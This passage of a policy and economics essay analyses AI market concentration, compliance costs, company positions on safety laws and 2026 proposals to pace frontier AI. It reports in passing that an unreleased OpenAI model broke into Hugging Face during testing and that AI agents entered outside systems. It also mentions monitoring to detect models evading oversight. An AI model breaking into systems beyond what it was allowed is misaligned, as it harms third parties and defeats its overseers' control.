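Goldstein and Salib dispute that AI is a natural monopoly, arguing that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large relative to the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, by one speculative estimate, while OpenAI expected revenue above $13 billion in 2025. A market of that size can support several companies that each pay for their own training.

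Their second argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Each gain in performance also requires a much larger increase in computing, so a developer that accepts a slightly weaker model saves a lot of money. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. However, the $5 million excludes the research behind the training run, which a newcomer would need to pay for or learn from others.

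Goldstein and Salib also doubt that users' data gives the leaders a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without a large customer base. OpenAI and Anthropic also overtook Google, which had looked like the natural monopolist in 2017, when it had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models.

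The two sides' views are closer than they seem. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that only a few companies compete at the frontier. A later paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leaders but also economies of scale that could lead to concentration.

They disagree about whether followers limit the leaders' power, and the evidence from 2026 supports both views. Open-weight models' share of American business use rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of business AI spending rose from 50 to 69 percent, according to Menlo Ventures. Customers apparently use cheap models for routine work and spend heavily on the best ones. If so, the number of developers near the frontier can keep growing while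 most of the money goes to two or three of them.

Several things make it easier for newcomers to join the three leaders. A company can download an open-weight model and improve it instead of starting from nothing. It can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Researchers built Alpaca, an early example, by training an open model on a closed model's output. Governments can help too. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None of these routes has yet put a newcomer clearly ahead of the three leaders, but they make it hard for the leaders to keep a safety agreement among themselves without worrying about outsiders.

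### What would compliance cost?

The burden of a safety mandate relative to revenue differs among developers for several reasons, the simplest of which is size. If the required risk assessments, outside tests and incident reports cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.08 percent of revenue at a company with $25 billion in revenue, 4 percent at one at California's $500 million threshold, and 40 percent at a start-up with $50 million. California avoids the last case by exempting smaller companies, but this leaves them outside the heaviest duties.

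The best-known official estimate of compliance costs is of little help here because it concerned products such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

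Penalties are easier to compare. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its March 2026 rate. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $750 million. A developer has much more reason to fight over the wording of the European rule, even if the paperwork costs the same.

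Delay could hurt the leaders far more than paperwork would. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first public closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. If a law had made American developers test each model for 90 days before release, Fable 5.1 would have come out on 30 November, almost four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Moonshot might have been slower too, since followers learn from the models that leaders release. Still, a delay that applies only to the leaders could eliminate most of their advantage, so they have a strong reason to ask who else a rule will cover.

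### Safeguards, customers and borders

A developer that already has strong safeguards would need to change less under a law that required them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation. Z.ai would have to change more under a rule requiring such refusals than a competitor whose models already refused. A refusal test reveals little about the quality of a company's wider safety work, but it is more informative than a published promise.

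Open weights create a more basic inequality. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block an abuser and withdraw the model if testers find a serious flaw. A developer that has published its weights can't do any of this for copies that others run, and users can remove its safeguards. A mandate to monitor use would therefore be an extra expense for OpenAI but might stop Moonshot from publishing weights.

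Open-weight models are capable enough to do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked them out from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

What a developer gains from a safety rule depends partly on its customers. A business that lets an AI agent edit its code or handle its records may pay more for a supplier that passes outside tests. Anthropic receives more than half of business API spending, so it should benefit most. OpenAI also sells to hundreds of millions of individuals, who are less likely to read a safety report, while Google could fund compliance from its other businesses. We might therefore expect the companies to have different preferences, but this doesn't prove that they act on them.

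As with other products, a rule on selling AI models can cover foreign developers more easily than a rule on training can. Open weights complicate even a rule on sales, because an American cloud company can offer a Chinese model that its developer never sold in the United States. Lawmakers could put the duty on the cloud company instead. Chinese models account for 89 percent of American companies' spending on open-weight models, and this duty would cover many of the businesses using them, but not a person who downloads a copy.

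### Core and fringe

How much the leaders fear outsiders depends on who the outsiders are, which varies with the definition of the frontier. The table lists the most important companies and omits many smaller ones.

| Definition | Core | Fringe |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the strongest public models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Moonshot, Amazon, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba |
| Within six months of the best, December 2026 | The same three, Moonshot and, only just, Amazon; possibly xAI | Z.ai and DeepSeek, close to the line; Meta, Alibaba |
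| Business API spending | Anthropic and OpenAI, with 86% | Google and all open-weight developers |
| California's heaviest duties | Developers above both thresholds, probably including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Developers with less revenue or smaller training runs, however capable their models |
| A rule on training that binds only American companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Meta | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

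Anthropic and OpenAI are in the core group in every row. Moonshot is the hardest to place because it is close enough to compete with them, but an American rule on how companies train their models might not cover it.

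## Which AI companies have backed which safety rules?

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a letter about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and undergo audits, and made them liable for some disasters. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and OpenAI opposed it. The two companies had nearly the same competitors, so the number of competitors can't explain why they took different positions, just as it couldn't explain why Philip Morris and Reynolds disagreed about the tobacco bill. The number of competitors might still help explain how AI companies treat safety measures that no law requires.

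### Promises before laws

In July 2023, the White House persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to make voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities before release. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable. The sixteen included xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

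Voluntary commitments can prepare an industry for a law or help it avoid one, and OpenAI and Anthropic used the same commitments in both ways in their letters of August 2024. OpenAI (2024) listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts it preferred to a state law. Anthropic (2024) pointed out that some companies still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It wanted the law to require every large developer to adopt a framework and describe it honestly.

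### What if a rival is less careful?

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also disclose the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

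The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but one careless company can still determine the minimum standard for everyone else. OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. In the same document, OpenAI gave "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as a reason for developers to work together on safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also suspected that its upcoming Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI still applied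 the 2025 version on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

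Anthropic promises to meet a higher standard in two situations that depend on its rivals. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
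- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.

Anthropic also gives a weaker promise to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it would not necessarily delay anything to do so. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

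The number of competitors matters in both companies' policies. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, independently of the others.

| Number of rivals | At least one is careless (OpenAI may loosen) | All are careful (Anthropic must match them) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |

The relevant measure here is the number of capable developers, regardless of market share. A company with 1 percent of the market can trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as one with 40 percent if its model is dangerous enough.

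Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for dropping its pause commitment, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The Cournot example would predict this, because more rivals raise the cost of a safety measure that one company adopts alone but not the cost of one that all companies adopt. A company in that position would drop its unilateral promise and keep asking for a common rule, but so would a company that found its promise expensive and wanted a respectable reason to break it.

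The change was also smaller than it looks, because the 2024 version of the policy already had a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic has still acted on its own since the change. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models later that month.

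In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a new monitoring system, though no law required it. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. If this raised a developer's entire unit cost by 20 percent in the Cournot market of three firms, the developer would lose 64 percent of its profit by adopting the system alone and 25 percent if all three had to adopt it. The true cost must be much lower, since OpenAI requires the monitoring only for some training and for Astra's use of tools, and customers don't treat rival models as identical. An alarming incident can apparently outweigh the cost of going first.

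### What did the companies want changed in California?

SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have to set up safety governance before training, assess the risks afterwards and submit to outside audits. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made companies that run large computing clusters check who their customers were.

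In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It mainly asked them to replace detailed rules, which the state could enforce before any harm had occurred, with a "deterrence model" that would give developers a reason to write good safety plans themselves. Lawmakers accepted many of its amendments. They removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, whose guidance Anthropic considered too rigid, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.

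They rejected others. In its August letter, Anthropic still objected to the customer checks, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the whistleblower protections, which it thought people could abuse. It also worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that ambiguous rules for auditors could distract them from safety. It concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

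Anthropic was therefore shaping the bill, and it seems to have slightly preferred the amended text to no law. This counts for more than a general statement of support because the company was judging a specific text that could soon reach the governor. But it had also asked for weaker enforcement, and got some of what it wanted.

In its letter about SB 1047, OpenAI argued that Washington should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported: one to back the new US AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research computing, and one to fund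 AI education. None of them would have given frontier developers duties like those in SB 1047. OpenAI was comparing a bill close to passage with a federal law that did not exist, so it is unclear from the letter whether it preferred a federal mandate to no mandate.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable for AI development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the state should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

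The next bill, SB 53, required much less. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill does not require audits or make developers liable for disasters, and each company largely decides what its framework contains. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, after the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The outcome was still in doubt because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so Anthropic was not endorsing a law that was certain to pass, as companies sometimes do.

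OpenAI took no public stance on SB 53 while lawmakers were debating it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. However, it wrote to Governor Newsom to ask California to align its requirements with federal and international ones instead of adding its own. Google's trade association TechNet opposed the bill as too broad and said the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the bill after Newsom signed it.

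### Where did seven companies stand?

Three other measures involve more companies. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is a law on frontier models similar to SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. A 2025 proposal for federal preemption would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

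The table gives each company's position and the main document or event behind it. A dash means the company's own position is unclear or the measure hardly concerned it.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditional support (letters, July and August 2024) | Support (statement, September 2025) | No official position in June 2025; welcomed the signed law | Signed, 2025 | Opposed the ten-year ban (Amodei, June 2025); prefers a federal standard |
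| OpenAI | Opposed (letter, August 2024) | Silent on the bill; asked for alignment with federal rules (letter, August 2025) | Welcomed the signed law | Signed, 2025 | Support (proposals to the White House, March 2025) |
| Google | Opposed (letter, 2024) | Opposed through TechNet | Opposed through an industry group | Signed with reservations, 2025 | Support (response on the AI Action Plan, 2025) |
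| Meta | Opposed (letter, 2024) | Silent on the bill | Opposed through three industry groups | Refused (statement, July 2025) | Support, 2025 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Signed, 2025 | Lobbyists reportedly backed the ten-year ban, June 2025 |
| xAI | Support (Musk's post, August 2024) | Silent | Silent | Signed the safety chapter only, 2025 | Silent |
| Mistral | – | – | – | Signed, 2025 | – |

Companies took several of these positions through trade associations, which makes them weaker evidence of any one member's views. For example, the Future of Life Institute says that Meta opposed the RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but other members of those groups may have cared more about the bill than Meta did.

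Signing the EU code is also weak evidence of support for regulation, because the AI Act already binds developers, and those that refuse to sign must prove compliance some other way. In 2023, while lawmakers were still writing the Act, OpenAI lobbied to spare models like GPT-4 from strict obligations, Google argued that the rules should target the products built on such models, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. Two of the three companies later signed the code.

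Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act by two years, and the company signed the Act's code of practice the same month. These actions are consistent, since a company that wants a law postponed can still take the easiest available route to complying with it.

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Google warned that Europe's rules could slow AI development there, particularly if they exposed trade secrets. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it counts as a signatory on the question of safety mandates.

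The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic changed its position on preemption, because the company opposed a federal override and later in 2025 said a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state ones. I don't think this is much of a change. The proposal it opposed would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal standard, and a company can reject that and still prefer one good national law to fifty state laws. In October 2026, an Anthropic draft leaked. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing.

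In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI suggested that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. This form of preemption favors a voluntary arrangement over binding state rules. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have opposed a binding federal law, but it weakens the company's 2024 argument that it wanted regulation and objected only to the level of government.

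### Who paid for the campaigns?

The largest sums went to groups that want to limit state regulation. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favours a single national policy, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups, and by February 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million on state elections.

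On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By these early figures, the groups opposed to state rules had more than eight times as much money.

The comparison is rough because it mixes commitments, plans and donations. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position, though it is still relevant. Election donations are also less informative than lobbying for a particular bill, because the candidates they support will vote on many issues. Still, Anthropic's donation is consistent with its stated support for regulation, and Meta's spending is more consistent with its opposition to the RAISE Act than with its silence on SB 53.

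Olson's theory of collective action explains some of this. Meta and Anthropic were each large enough to pay for a campaign alone, and they did so for opposite purposes.

### Do size thresholds clear the leaders of self-interest?

Anthropic has repeatedly favored sparing smaller developers from safety rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large developers supported the rules in order to burden small ones. In its August 2024 letter, it noted with apparent approval that SB 1047 would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while "largely exempting smaller players". In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, it recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that it might harm smaller companies.

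Exempting some firms from a rule can further reduce the profits of the firms it covers. In the five-firm Cournot market, a mandate on every firm costs each one 19 percent of its profit, but if the law exempts two firms, each of the other three loses 51 percent. A leader that wanted to use the rule against its small rivals would therefore be unlikely to ask for them to be exempted.

But this assumes that the exempt firms compete directly with the leaders, and most start-ups below the thresholds don't; they are more likely to be customers. Exempting them does Anthropic very little harm and removes a powerful objection to the bill. The thresholds are therefore evidence against the claim that leaders want to crush small start-ups, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a leader hopes to burden another large company.

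SB 1047 offers a way to check that second possibility. Anthropic wrote that the safety plans the bill required were similar to frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, while some other companies had none. If low compliance costs made companies support the bill, all three should have backed it. Only Anthropic did, with reservations, even though Google had far more money to spend on compliance. Musk's xAI also supported the bill, although it had published no such framework at the time.

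A desire to raise rivals' costs can't explain the overall pattern, but it could have influenced Anthropic, which may have expected to satisfy auditors more easily than Google or OpenAI could.

Smaller companies and their investors also disagreed about the bill. Imbue, a small developer that expected the bill might one day cover its models, said it "strikes an appropriate balance", according to *Support for SB 1047*, a campaign page. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in start-ups, told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". The bill's threshold would have exempted most of the firm's start-ups, but many of them build on models from larger companies that it would have covered. If one of those companies decided not to release a free model, the start-ups would lose the use of it.

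### Do companies that release weights behave differently?

Developers can't control copies of open-weight models, so a rule that makes developers responsible for misuse is a greater risk to those that publish weights. Meta fits this explanation best. At the time of these debates it published the weights of its main models, and it opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, refused to sign the EU code and asked for open-source exemptions in Europe.

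Open weights probably explain why Meta objected so consistently, but the other companies fit this explanation less well. Mistral also publishes weights, but it signed the code. xAI had released the weights of its first Grok model five months before Musk supported SB 1047. Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed, so open weights can't explain why they opposed that bill.

The type of rule may matter more. SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU code mainly concern assessing, documenting and reporting risks, which a developer can do before publishing a model. SB 1047 would also have tied a developer's liability to misuse by others, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, however well it has documented the risks.

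Seven companies are too few for a statistical test of any of this. Suppose three of the seven release weights and three oppose a law. By chance alone, the two groups would be identical one time in 35 and would share at least two companies 37 percent of the time. The real data are worse, because some positions are unknown and the companies belong to many of the same trade associations.

### Did positions follow rivals, elections or incidents?

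The number of developers grew quickly while lawmakers were debating these bills, at least by the OECD's broad count. Over the same period, Anthropic gave SB 1047 hesitant support and later endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53 once it was law. This timing alone doesn't show that more competition made either company more favorable to regulation.

But the companies were responding to different bills. SB 53 dropped the audits and liability that had drawn much of the opposition in 2024, so a company could have opposed the 2024 bill and accepted SB 53 without changing its preferences. To show that competition had changed a company's mind, we would need its opinion of the same text at two dates, as we have for DuPont in 1980 and 1986. We don't have this for any company in the table.

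The companies' voluntary policies are stronger evidence that competition has an effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened or qualified promises that applied only to themselves, and both mentioned competing developers when they did so. Each could do this without changing its position on binding laws.

Elections affected the choice between state and federal rules. A company that asked for federal regulation in August 2024 was asking a government that had already issued an executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in December he told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI, Google and Meta could repeat their request for federal leadership in 2025, but by then it was much less likely to lead to a strict mandate.

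Incidents have had a clearer effect on what companies do themselves. OpenAI extended its monitoring and slowed some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but the state laws and the EU code were already in place by then. None of the positions in the table followed a disaster comparable to Bhopal, so they can't show whether such a disaster would make the industry welcome a mandate.

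The prospect of conflicting state laws probably influenced the companies more. Every American developer that explained its position on preemption mentioned the cost or confusion of different state rules. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in exchange for lawmakers' agreement to amend it the following year. The changes reduced that problem by bringing the act closer to SB 53, and they cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law while asking for a federal one.

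Complying with one set of disclosure rules also makes a similar set easier to accept. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework to cover both SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause about careless rivals, remains a separate document, so OpenAI can keep revising its own promises while meeting its legal requirements.

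## Why did AI leaders call for limits on the pace of development in 2026?

The laws that AI companies had accepted by early 2026 mostly required them to assess and disclose risks. Later that year, the heads of several frontier developers asked for limits on how fast their companies make models more capable, which could be a much greater burden than the existing requirements.

### From a staff letter to two proposals

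Employees took the first public step on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case they were ever needed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

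OpenAI cautiously endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to slow AI down "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was time to limit the pace of AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe.

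Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

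Two more detailed proposals appeared on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

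| | Amodei's proposal | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities |
| Who applies it | A government agency, under a new law | Developers that adopt the same standards |
| How it could change | The agency could lengthen the wait | The cap could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve |
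| Other duties | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold |
| Steps already taken alone | A 14-day wait, and a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's first stage of training | A pause in training and evaluating its most capable models |

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. OpenAI's proposal left open both its thresholds and how to pass them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

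### How much would a waiting period slow them down?

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They expect a fairly small effect because a developer that can't use its newest model for research carries on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

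Forecasts made with a model from the AI Futures Project are similar to the project's own estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

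These are rough figures from a single forecasting model, but they suggest the proposal falls short of Amodei's own goal. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting continued to add 2.1 days of delay, as it does in Gould and Bostock's 60-day case, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days. The true figure would probably be higher, since each day adds less as the wait gets longer.

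The rule also protects current income, because a developer could sell its new model during the wait, provided that it did not use the model to improve future ones. If a rule instead delayed the sale itself by 60 days, a $25 billion business whose new model would raise revenue by 20 percent would lose about $820 million in sales.

### Were the incidents a shared shock?

During the summer, models from several companies entered outside computer systems. If the companies share a reputation, these incidents could have given even the most careful developer a reason to want rules for the others, as the Bhopal disaster did for chemical makers.

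Amodei's September essay fits this idea. He asked every frontier developer to act as though the OpenAI incident had happened to it. Union Carbide's chairman had similarly called Bhopal an industry issue, but he was trying to spread the blame for his own company's accident, while Amodei was writing about a competitor's. Amodei could have used the incident to advertise Anthropic's models instead, though that would have been awkward because Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own by then.

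The timing also partly supports the break-in as a cause. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, a week before the employees' letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. But collecting more than a thousand signatures across rival companies probably took longer than a week, so the incident may have added support to an effort already under way.

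The case for a reputational shock is weaker for AI than it was for chemicals. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Researchers also cannot repeat Barnett and King's test on Anthropic, the developer that has called for limits most insistently, because it had no publicly traded shares in July. The incidents may have prompted the calls for limits mainly by changing what executives believed about their own technology, without much pressure from customers or the public.

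Faster progress would have given AI leaders a reason to worry even without the incidents. In November, OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predicted text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The acceleration and the incidents happened within months of each other, so their effects are as hard to separate as those of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation in 1986.

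### Can rivals agree on a speedometer?

A common limit requires a measure that competitors trust. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because it measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

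Pachocki proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other proposals would (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss had serious flaws as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

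Older OpenAI models show the size of this gap. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Pachocki had already listed this problem among the weaknesses of his proposal. Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Developers could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended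 ways.

Kaplan also suggested tracking a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking these as well would make cheating harder but give companies more to argue about.

The choice of measure matters because an agreement lasts only if its members can detect cheating. In the earlier Cournot example, three firms kept a voluntary safety agreement because they feared a harsher law. They could sustain it at interest rates of up to about 27 percent if cheating took one year to detect, but only up to about 13 percent if a misleading measure hid the cheating for two years.

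Publishing the figures may itself help, because in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, pacing can collapse when a firm can build a large lead in secret. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki conceded that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan, at a rival company, responded with comparable figures. Agreement on an actual limit will be harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree.

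### What may competitors lawfully agree to?

Even if the developers agreed, the agreement might be illegal. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually share safety research or develop a common test. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier legally, because customers lose something they would have had under competition.

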